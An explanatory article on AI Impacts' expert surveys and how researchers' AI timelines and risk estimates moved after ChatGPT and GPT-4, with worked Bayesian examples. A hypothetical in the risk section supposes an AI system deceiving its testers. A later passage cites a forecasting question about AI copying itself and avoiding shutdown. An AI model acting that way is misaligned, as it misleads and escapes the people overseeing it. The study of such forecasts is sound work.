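# How machine learning researchers' AI timelines and risk estimates changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4

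## The two groups and their disagreement before ChatGPT

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level, usually the ability to do everything human workers do. A risk estimate is a probability that AI leads to catastrophe, including human extinction. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has collected both from people who publish at the leading machine learning venues. It ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

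Between the second and third rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. The researchers' combined date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability they gave to the worst outcomes did not rise. People who work on preventing AI catastrophe had mostly expected earlier dates already, and many of them put the risk far higher, so the researchers moved towards them on timelines but not on risk. This raises the question of why the two groups had disagreed when they were watching the same technology.

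### Who belongs to which group

The broad field consists of researchers who publish at general machine learning and AI venues, whatever they think about AI risk. Most machine learning work is published at conferences, and the 2022 survey contacted researchers who had published at two of the most prestigious, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. Someone in this group might work on image recognition or optimisation, and their job does not involve studying catastrophic risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on both surveys. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal", the top answer, about when human-level AI would arrive.

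The survey team suspects that it undercounts researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the 2024 round. The team's reason is that these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

The risk-focused communities are people and organisations whose work or social circle centres on preventing catastrophe from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley is an early example, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was another. Some members write machine learning papers, but others are philosophers, forecasters, grant-makers or policy people, and many have never submitted anything to NeurIPS. A survey of the broad field can use the author names in a conference programme. The risk-focused communities have no membership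 list, so whoever runs a survey has to choose which organisations and contacts to start from, and different choices can give quite different averages.

The two groups overlap. A researcher who presents work on AI safety at ICML belongs to both, and will appear in the ESPAI sample as a member of the broad field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that such people are probably more likely than others to respond. It also gives a rough upper limit on their share. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the form explained as meaning that the topic was a particular interest of theirs. Nearly everyone who works on AI risk for a living should have chosen that option, but presumably so did some people who are merely interested in the subject, so the true share is probably below a tenth.

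AI Impacts is itself in or near the overlap between the two groups. The *FAQ* acknowledges that its listed affiliations connect it with the AI safety community, so the best-known measurement of the broad field's views comes from people with ties to the other group.

### What the survey asked

The survey has two definitions of human-level AI. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore jobs where being human is part of the requirement, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI would exist even if firms had not yet bought the machines. They are also asked to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so their HLMI forecasts leave out the chance that a war or a collapse interferes.

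The second is full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives once machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As with HLMI, the test is feasibility: "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task". In 2022, respondents put FAOL about a century later than HLMI, although a world with HLMI would seem to have FAOL already or be close to it. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap. A date for "human-level AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the respondent was given.

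A timeline in these surveys is a single year, and it takes a few steps to produce. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance of HLMI within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. Call the result F_i(t), the probability that person i gives to HLMI existing within t years. They then average the curves over all n respondents,

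F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n,

and find the t at which F(t) reaches 0.5. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the results page for that round, gives t as 36.6 years. A headline date of 2060 does not mean, then, that half of researchers expect HLMI by 2060. It means that the average of their probabilities passes 50% in that year, and the individual curves underneath are scattered over almost every combination of date and probability.

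In the survey's oldest question about risk, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, came to think the last label was ambiguous because respondents might also use it for outcomes that were terrible but less severe than extinction. She therefore added two direct questions, as she explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). Respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the probability that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI systems. A third version, with a limit of 100 years, was added in 2023.

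Extinction-level risk in these direct questions includes both human extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose any say over their affairs. AI Impacts acknowledges that it cannot tell how respondents split their probability between the two, though some evidence suggests that literal extinction gets the smaller share. Unlike the older question, the direct questions don't assume that HLMI will arrive, so a person who doubts that it ever will could give them a lower probability without being more optimistic about HLMI.

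### Why these numbers are judgements

Researchers cannot estimate the risk of extinction from HLMI by counting past cases, as an insurer does with floods, because there are no known cases to count. A researcher who answers "5%" to the extinction question is reporting how strongly she believes something, based on some mixture of technical knowledge, argument and mood. AI Impacts told respondents as much in 2022, and asked only for their "current best guesses". In a 2026 interview relayed by International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade not unreasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

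The answers behave like judgements as well. In 2022 the survey asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and asked others how probable HLMI was within a given number of years. As Grace reports, the first group's combined forecast came out at 29 years and the second group's at 46. The risk questions have their own oddity. Catastrophe through loss of control is one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be the more probable of the two, yet its median in 2022 was 10% against 5% for the general question. (Different people answered each, and 5% and 10% are neighbouring round numbers, so chance may be enough to explain it.)

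The numbers are still useful, but these problems limit what they can be used for. Grace and colleagues describe them as educated guesses from people who know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. The guesses in any one survey deserve little trust. A change between surveys is better evidence, because if a quirk of wording raises every answer by the same amount in both, subtracting one result from the other removes its effect. This works only if the quirk stays constant and the same sort of people answer each time.

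### The gap in mid-2022

In the summer of 2022, the broad field's combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2060 (2059 in the first write-up), and the field's median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, had a median forecast of 2040 for transformative AI, a related milestone. Informal polls of people at risk-focused organisations around 2021 produced median probabilities of 10% to 30% for an existential catastrophe from AI, depending on the wording and on who received the poll.

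The size of the disagreement depends a good deal on which risk-focused people one asks and what one asks them. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, had given a date of 2060 the year before, the same as the field's. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 15 specialists in existential risk about the danger from AI. Their median was 4.75%, no higher than the field's, although the question was narrower, covering only literal extinction by 2100.

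### Two explanations

According to the information explanation, the two groups disagreed about AI because one had evidence or arguments that the other had not taken in. Similarly, two friends might disagree about whether a drive will take one hour or two because only one of them has heard that a bridge is closed, and they would agree once she told the other.

Either group could have been the one with information the other lacked. The risk-focused group had spent years on arguments about misaligned goals and on trends in computing power, which a specialist in computer vision had no professional reason to follow. But people who build these systems know first-hand where they fail, and many of them thought that the risk-focused group did not. In the 2022 survey, nearly six in ten respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risk came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings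 of AI research.

The selection explanation is that people already inclined to high or low estimates joined different groups. The group with higher estimates need not know anything that the other doesn't. A student who finds the extinction argument compelling may look for a job at a risk organisation, while one who finds it silly carries on with robotics. A poll of each workplace ten years later would partly measure the views that led people to apply there. Selection can also affect the broad field, since someone who thinks that AI is likely to kill everyone has a reason not to spend a career improving it.

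Both could be true at once, and they are hard to tell apart with a single survey. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The paper leaves open whether thinking about the subject had taught them something or they had thought about it because it already worried them.

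### From one survey to the next

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a lot of new information reached everyone at about the same time, which makes the period look at first like an experiment on this question.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | AI Impacts surveys authors from NeurIPS and ICML |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter |
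| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk |
| 5 to 24 October 2023 | AI Impacts surveys authors from six venues |

Two kinds of news reached researchers together and are hard to separate. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were evidence about what AI could do, while the two open letters were warnings that combined arguments with social pressure. The first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It appeared in the same month as GPT-4 and used that model as its threshold, so a researcher could hardly take in the warning without also hearing about GPT-4's capabilities.

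The second was a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It mattered mainly because of who signed it. International Business Times names Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, among the signatories, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. Researchers who published at NeurIPS saw Bengio as a colleague who understood the research.

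AI Impacts lists 2023 articles in *The New York Times*, *The Economist*, *Vox* and elsewhere that cited the 2022 survey, so some people who answered the October 2023 survey may already have read what their colleagues had said the year before. Governments were also starting to act on AI, but some of that activity came too late to influence the answers. President Biden, for example, issued his executive order on AI on 30 October, six days after the survey closed.

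ESPAI did not run a round in January 2023, when it could have surveyed researchers who had seen ChatGPT but neither of the letters.

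## What the information and selection explanations predict

The existing surveys can still help separate the two explanations if it is clear what each predicts when groups that disagree see the same surprising event. This takes a little mathematics, because simply subtracting one group's estimate from the other's can give the wrong answer about whether the groups have moved closer together.

### How shared evidence moves a risk estimate

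Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 5% is odds of 1/19 and 30% is odds of 3/7. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

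Suppose the broad field puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% and a risk-focused group puts it at 30%. Researchers then catch an AI system deceiving its testers, and both groups think this was twice as likely to happen if the danger is real than if it isn't. The field's odds double from 1/19 to 2/19, which raises its probability to about 9.5%. The other group's odds double from 3/7 to 6/7, which raises its probability to about 46%.

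The gap between the groups grew from 25 percentage points to almost 37, although they saw the same event and agree completely about what it means. It grew because doubling the odds adds only a few points to a probability near zero and many more to one near the middle of the scale. Measuring the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removes this effect. Because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, a likelihood ratio of 2 adds ln 2, about 0.69, to everyone's log-odds, so the groups stay 2.1 apart.

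The selection explanation predicts that when both groups read evidence the same way, people who joined with different starting points stay the same distance apart, even though nobody is being stubborn.

Suppose instead that the risk-focused group had already counted the evidence, perhaps because its members had seen similar behaviour in earlier systems. Then only the field's estimate moves, to 9.5%, and the log-odds gap shrinks from 2.1 to 1.4. The information explanation then accounts for a third of the original disagreement, and something else has to account for the rest.

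A group that expects new evidence can also adjust its estimates before the evidence arrives. Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, explained the reasoning in a May 2023 essay, after noticing that many people became more worried each time a better model appeared. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, so a scary-smart GPT-6 should add only 8 points.

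The same rule limits how far anyone can consistently move. If H is the catastrophe and E is the event, then P(H) is at least P(E) × P(H given E), and so

P(H given E) ≤ P(H) / P(E).

If a group's estimate was 30% and it had been 90% sure of seeing something like GPT-4, the model's arrival can raise that estimate to at most 33%. For the same news to raise the field's estimate from 5% to 9.5%, the field must have given the event a probability of about 53% or less. A large change after GPT-4 therefore suggests that the model surprised people or that they had not thought through what they already expected.

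Carlsmith suspects that the second problem is common and says he has had it himself. He had expected language models to improve fast, yet he still became more worried when he used the new ones. Some years earlier he had published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these imply a risk of under 8% if such AI is built, but he soon realised that he expected to be far more frightened when the time came than that risk would warrant. This kind of change still fits the information explanation, which covers what people have taken in as well as what was available to them. But it means that a rise in worry just after a new model appears doesn't prove that anyone got new information from it.

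This assumes that the groups agree on the likelihood ratio, and they may not. Someone who thinks chatbots have no bearing on extinction has a ratio of 1 and should not change their estimate. Someone else might find it reassuring that GPT-4 follows requests in plain English, and so have a ratio below 1. The log-odds gap can then grow or shrink even if everyone saw the same event and reasoned correctly from their own assumptions.

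### How shared evidence moves a timeline

Timelines need a different calculation because the answer is a length of time. The simplest model gives human-level AI the same chance of arriving every year. If that yearly rate is h, the probability that it has still not arrived after t years is e^(−ht). The median wait is the t at which this falls to one half, so

median wait = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h.

A median wait of 40 years corresponds to a rate of about 1.7% a year, and a median wait of 20 years to about 3.5%.

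Suppose one group expects to wait 40 years and a second group expects to wait 20, and ChatGPT then convinces everyone that progress is twice as fast as they had thought. Both waits halve, to 20 years and 10. The gap falls from 20 years to 10, but the first group still expects to wait twice as long as the second. If instead the second group had already accounted for the faster progress, only the first would change its estimate, from 40 years to 20, and the disagreement would disappear.

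| | Before | Both groups learn | Only the first group learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, first group | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Risk, second group | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| Gap in percentage points | 25 | 37 | 20 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Median wait, first group | 40 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Median wait, second group | 20 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Gap in years | 20 | 10 | 0 |
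| Ratio of waits | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If two groups shorten their timelines by the same proportion, the gap between them in years also shrinks. A narrower gap in years alone is therefore not evidence that one group has learned what the other already knew.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure. It suits news about the pace of progress, but is less suited to news that part of the expected work is already done. If both groups conclude that ten years of the expected work are done, one group's wait falls from 40 years to 30 and the other's from 20 to 10. The difference stays at 20 years, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3. A comparison of timelines is most convincing when both the difference in years and the ratio shrink.

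Surveys usually report calendar dates, which must be converted to waiting times before answers from different years can be compared. If the chance of human-level AI arriving is the same every year, then after a year without it, the median wait stays the same and the median date moves a year later. A forecaster who answers 2060 in two surveys a year apart has therefore shortened her expected wait by a year.

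### Tests that could separate the explanations

If the risk-focused group had information that the broad field lacked, an event that supplied it should move the field's estimates more than the risk-focused group's, with changes measured in log-odds for risk and as proportions for the expected wait until advanced AI. If selection produced the gap and both groups interpreted the event the same way, their estimates should move by the same amount. Testing this requires forecasts from both groups before and after the event, because a halving of the field's expected wait narrows the proportional gap only if the risk-focused group's wait fell by less than half. If the field was instead the better-informed group, years of watching chatbots make basic mistakes should have moved the risk-focused group's estimates towards the field's.

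Real information should also change some answers more than others. GPT-4 was direct evidence about how soon machines will write essays or computer code, but much weaker evidence about how soon they will fold laundry. If forecasts for every task moved by the same proportion, a general change of mood or a change in who answered would explain that better than anything people learned from using GPT-4.

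The same reasoning suggests that GPT-4 should affect risk estimates less directly than timelines. Consider a researcher who is 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually and gives a 5.6% chance of catastrophe if it does, which makes her overall risk about 5%. If GPT-4 raises the 90% to 99% and leaves the 5.6% unchanged, her overall risk rises only to 5.5%, however much earlier she expects human-level AI to arrive. Carlsmith gives a similar example, which he credits to Katja Grace, of a boater who is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead and thinks that one in ten waterfalls would kill her. Once she is certain about the waterfall, her chance of dying rises from 8% to 10%, and a rise to 50% would need some other reason. For AI, an earlier date could be such a reason, since it leaves less time to make AI safe, but that effect is indirect. Researchers who bring their dates forward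 and leave their risk estimates unchanged may therefore be responding sensibly to evidence that was mostly about dates. Their steady risk estimates would then be weak evidence about whether selection explains the gap on risk.

Both explanations are about individual people, but a repeated cross-section such as ESPAI uses a new sample each time, so it cannot show whether a given person's answers changed. A panel can show this because the same people answer the same questions twice. If researchers learned from ChatGPT, those who gave late dates in 2022 should give earlier ones when asked again.

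The information explanation predicts that hearing the arguments for AI risk will change newcomers' estimates more than those of people who already know the arguments and have little left to learn from them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the same 89 people before and after a Harvard event where Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. Among those who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

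Another result from the same evening fits that explanation less well. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who did not, but afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher. If the arguments carry lasting information, the newcomers should have started lower and ended at about the same level. The newcomers may have been unusual, because they chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, or they may have been reacting to a persuasive speaker an hour after hearing him. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that the audience may have felt some social pressure to give higher numbers. A second survey a few months later would help show how much of the change came from learning.

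Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. But, as with the similar pattern in ESPAI, people may have read about AI safety because they were already concerned. The sample also included AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme, who would be both familiar and concerned whichever explanation is true. Field then assigned short readings at random, which avoids these problems, and found no clear effect. However, each passage took only a few minutes to read and the 87 participants were split among four passages, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

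Finally, researchers can have people who disagree share as much information as possible, then measure the gap that remains. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in the spring of 2023 and reported the outcome in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting world events. Over eight weeks the participants read background material and argued with each other, and by the end each side could summarise the other's case well. The median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, or about 8% in log-odds, and many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with the arguments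 they had heard.

That result counts against a simple information explanation, at least for those 22 people, but it doesn't establish selection. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Selection into different organisations can't explain disagreements within one organisation. The people who disagree may have different priors, the assumptions they held before looking at the evidence. The sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Selection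 would explain how people with similar priors came to be in the same group, but not where those priors came from.

Rosenberg and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any single observation could settle the matter. Each side's current forecast is already an average of the forecasts it would make after each possible answer to a future question, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. If the two sides would agree after either a yes or a no, their whole disagreement must be about how likely the yes is. The participants did not disagree in that way. One of the study's best questions with an answer due by 2030 was whether evaluators would discover AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. One of its top questions was expected to close about 5% of the gap.

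### Why the explanations can mix

Both explanations can apply to the same person. Someone at a computer vision laboratory might be convinced by an argument for AI risk, which is an effect of information, and then leave for a safety organisation, which is an effect of selection.

Her move also lowers the average estimate in both groups. Suppose the argument raised her estimate from 5% to 15%, and her new colleagues average 30%. The broad field loses one of its higher estimates, and the safety organisation gains one below its average. If an argument persuades many people like her, the field's average could stay almost unchanged because they leave the field.

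People can also differ in how much this type of argument affects them. Rosenberg and colleagues found the concerned group more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. If everyone hears the case for AI risk and only the people who like that style of reasoning join the risk-focused communities, then the argument is why they joined, but repeating it to everyone else would achieve very little. Once people have joined, their colleagues influence them too. Both sides in the study said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds.

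None of this shows who is wrong. Most people who work for anti-smoking charities believed that smoking was harmful before they applied, and they were right. The broad field is also self-selected, and Kestin and Soares mention career choice as one possible reason why AI researchers' estimates are too low. But selection does change how much weight to put on the number of people who agree. If an organisation attracts only people who already think the risk is high, a hundred employees who say 30% provide much less evidence than a hundred strangers who reached 30% independently. Sarma and colleagues have a related worry about forecasters and AI laboratories, whose shared social networks and incentives can lead them to make the same mistakes.

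### Other ways for a gap to close

Two groups can also come to give similar answers without anyone learning anything about AI, for example when new people enter the field. If 500 newcomers who put the risk at 20% join 1,000 researchers who put it at 5%, the average doubles to 10% even though nobody has changed their mind. The median stays at 5% because the original researchers are still the majority. A rising average with a steady median is therefore a reason to check who has joined. If enough people joined because ChatGPT impressed them, they could shift the median timeline too.

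Researchers may also have voiced more worry because doing so became more socially acceptable. A researcher who privately thought in 2022 that AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might have said 2%, or avoided the subject, because her colleagues would have laughed. After Bengio and the heads of the main AI companies signed a public statement about extinction, 10% was a respectable answer. If so, public statements should have changed more than anonymous survey answers, and answers about risk more than forecasts of when a machine will write a good essay. This explanation is hard to separate from learning, though, because a respected expert's signature is also evidence. Carlsmith counts experts signing letters and quitting their jobs among the things that could reasonably make a person more worried, provided she had not expected them.

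Respondents could also copy numbers they have read. Few researchers have already thought through a probability of extinction when a survey arrives, and a figure from a news article is an easy place to start. Answers should then cluster more tightly around the figure the press reported. But copying would bring the groups together only if researchers copied the other group's numbers. The figures that newspapers took from the 2022 survey were the field's own estimates, so researchers who copied them in 2023 would have pulled the results back towards 2060 and 5%.

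## Timelines in the AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

Measuring how far the broad field moved requires forecasts collected in the same way before and after ChatGPT. ESPAI comes close to providing them because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical over four rounds, apart from small edits to some task descriptions and a few additions.

### Who gets which question

AI Impacts invites people who published at its chosen venues in the previous year. For 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, because a different survey was using the other half, as Grace and colleagues explain. For 2023 it wrote to everyone it could find who had published at six venues, a total of 20,066 email addresses. It received 2,778 responses, up from 738 in 2022 and 352 in 2016. For 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. According to Portfolio,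 the team analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

The survey software gives each person only a random selection of the questions. The 2023 survey collected 1,714 usable forecasts of HLMI and 774 of FAOL, from different people. Because the questions were assigned at random, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates must come mostly from the questions rather than the people answering them.

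The FAOL group gives a date for the automation of all occupations only after making some other forecasts. Respondents first estimate when machines could take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the most popular category for this last occupation was computer and mathematical work, which is roughly what the respondents do.

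A separate random draw assigns each respondent one of two question forms for the whole survey. Half say how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities form). The other half give the chance that it happens within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years form). For HLMI, the last period is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier round, which the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

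The team cleans some answers before analyzing them. It discards forecasts in which the probability falls over time, since an event with a 40% chance of happening within ten years can't have a 30% chance of happening within twenty. If someone enters "2033" instead of a number of years, the team changes it to 10. In the 2023 data, the team replaced "never" with 100 million years.

### From three numbers to one date

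Take the respondent from the earlier example, who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. The gamma curve that the analysts fit to her answers also covers the years she said nothing about. It starts at zero today, rises towards 100% and can have a long tail. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, and a computer looks for the pair that makes

(F(8) − 0.1)² + (F(25) − 0.5)² + (F(60) − 0.9)²

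as small as possible. For this respondent a shape of 2 and a scale of 15 years is close to the best choice. With a shape of 2 the curve has a simple formula,

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/15) e^(−t/15),

which gives 10.0% at 8 years, 49.6% at 25 and 90.8% at 60.

Suppose a second respondent gets the fixed-years form and answers 5% within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 40% within 40. The same formula with 29 in place of 15 gives 4.7%, 15.2% and 40.1%, and the curve reaches 50% after about 49 years. He never gave a date for 50%, so this one comes from extending the curve past 40 years, the last point he forecast.

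The analysts then average the two curves year by year. After 34 years, the first respondent's curve is at 66% and the second's is at 33%, so the average is just under 50%. It reaches 50% a few months later. If these two people were the whole sample in 2023, the headline date would be 2057.

Adding a third respondent who answers "never" shows why the team averages probabilities instead of dates. Her curve stays at zero for any year that matters, which pushes the combined date back from about 34 years to about 59. Averaging the three people's own 50% dates would instead give about 33 million years. The same thing happens with the real data. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 round, found that the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

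A curve with two adjustable numbers can always match two answers exactly, but not always three. Adamczewski found that in the worst fits, the curve tended to match two of the answers and miss the third by a wide margin. One person thought the milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The missed answer was always the one for 10% or 90%, never the one for 50%. He also found that more flexible curves hardly change the combined forecast. This problem therefore probably has little effect on the 50% dates.

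### The dates in four rounds

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait | 50% chance of FAOL | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

The paper by Grace and colleagues gives the 2016 survey's date for full automation of labor (FAOL) as 2136 in its text but 2138 in a table, which makes little difference here. The 2024 dates are the ones Portfolio reports.

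The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years between the first two rounds, then by 13 years in about fourteen months.

The dates for a 10% chance followed a different pattern. For HLMI, the date was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. For FAOL, it was 2036, 2050 and 2037 in the same surveys. Even after GPT-4, researchers gave a later date for a 10% chance of HLMI than those surveyed in 2016 had. This is partly because 2025 was nine years away in 2016 but only about two years away in October 2023.

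### What GPT-3 had not changed

In 2020, between the first two rounds, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs on request. Many machine learning researchers had used it by the summer of 2022, but the forecast date for HLMI in that year's survey was almost the same as in 2016.

The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022. Six years of that drop is just the time that passed between the surveys, so the forecast date barely changed. This does not quite mean that researchers' views stayed the same, since good and bad surprises over those six years roughly cancelled out in the combined forecast.

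Perhaps there were few surprises. A researcher who expected human-level AI in 45 years presumably expected some impressive systems before then, and GPT-3 may have been one of them.

Another possibility is that progress in language made up for disappointments elsewhere, and answers to the survey's narrower questions give this some support. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in later rounds placed 15 of the 18 specific tasks from the 2016 survey further into the future than respondents in 2016 had. Forecasts for three of the four occupations also moved later, and the FAOL date moved back by 28 years. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so some of that 28-year change could be chance.

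Finally, many researchers may not have taken in what GPT-3 implied. Someone who worked on robot arms had no particular need to try it, whereas ChatGPT was free, ran in a browser and was a common topic of conversation. ChatGPT belonged to the same family of models as GPT-3, so if the big change in timelines came from using such a system firsthand, some of the evidence behind the change was already available in mid-2022. This would fit the information explanation, since people in the risk-focused communities had been following these models closely for years. But GPT-4 was a better model than anything the 2022 respondents could have used, and the ESPAI data cannot separate the effect of a better model from the effect of trying one for the first time.

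### Was the change in 2023 larger than chance?

Different people answered in 2022 and 2023, so the results would differ somewhat even if nobody in the field had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues checked for this with Yuen's test, which compares two averages after removing a share of the highest and lowest answers from each group, and so suits data in which a few people say "never". They applied it to the half of the sample who directly stated a year for a 50% chance.

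The average answer for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years, p = .0001), and the average for FAOL was 37.5 years shorter (95% confidence interval 13 to 62 years, p = .0052). Chance variation in who replied is therefore unlikely to explain the changes, but the test does not account for systematic differences in who replied.

The test excludes people given the fixed-years form, but their combined forecast for HLMI also moved 12 years closer, from 46 years away to 34. The combined forecast of people who stated years directly went from 29 years away to 17.

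Researchers still disagreed widely in the 2023 survey, and two picked at random could easily differ by more than the 2022 and 2023 averages did. Adamczewski found that respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median answer of 50%, but 15% of them said 10% or less and another 15% said 95% or more.

### Why distant dates moved so much further

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier and the date for HLMI 13 years earlier, while forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved an average of 1.0 year earlier. This can look as if researchers changed their minds mainly about the far future and hardly at all about the next decade, which would be strange after a year of surprising new products.

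Most of that contrast comes from measuring in calendar years. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 to 93, and each of these is a cut of about 35%. The waits for a 10% chance fell by at least as much, from 7 years to 4 for HLMI and from 28 to 14 for FAOL. If every wait shrinks by 35% while one year passes, a milestone that was w years away gets a new date that differs from the old one by

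1 − 0.35w years.

This moves the date 49 years earlier for a milestone that was 142 years away, 12 years earlier for one that was 37 years away, and only about one year earlier for a task that was 6 years away. The date for a task that was 3 years away doesn't change, because the wait shortens only by the year that has passed.

The flatness of the FAOL curve also exaggerates the movement. By Adamczewski's calculation, the 2023 FAOL curve takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, while the HLMI curve takes 16. If everyone added five percentage points to their probabilities at every date, the HLMI date would move about 3 years earlier and the FAOL date about 10. The 48-year shift in the FAOL date therefore needn't reflect a large change in views about automation.

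The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has followed a similar pattern. FAOL came 104 years after HLMI in the 2022 forecasts, 69 years after it in 2023 and 56 in 2024. In each of those rounds, though, the wait for FAOL was about four times the wait for HLMI, so the narrowing gap doesn't necessarily mean that researchers' answers were becoming more consistent.

### The 39 tasks

The task forecasts can show whether researchers shortened their timelines equally for all abilities or more for some than for others, as one would expect if they were learning from GPT-4.

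The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Respondents estimated when each would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, if it chose to. Each person saw four tasks, so each task received around 250 forecasts. In the combined forecast, all but six tasks would be feasible within ten years. AI Impacts singled out three that researchers expected within five: building a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tuning a language model without help, and producing a new song that sounds like Taylor Swift.

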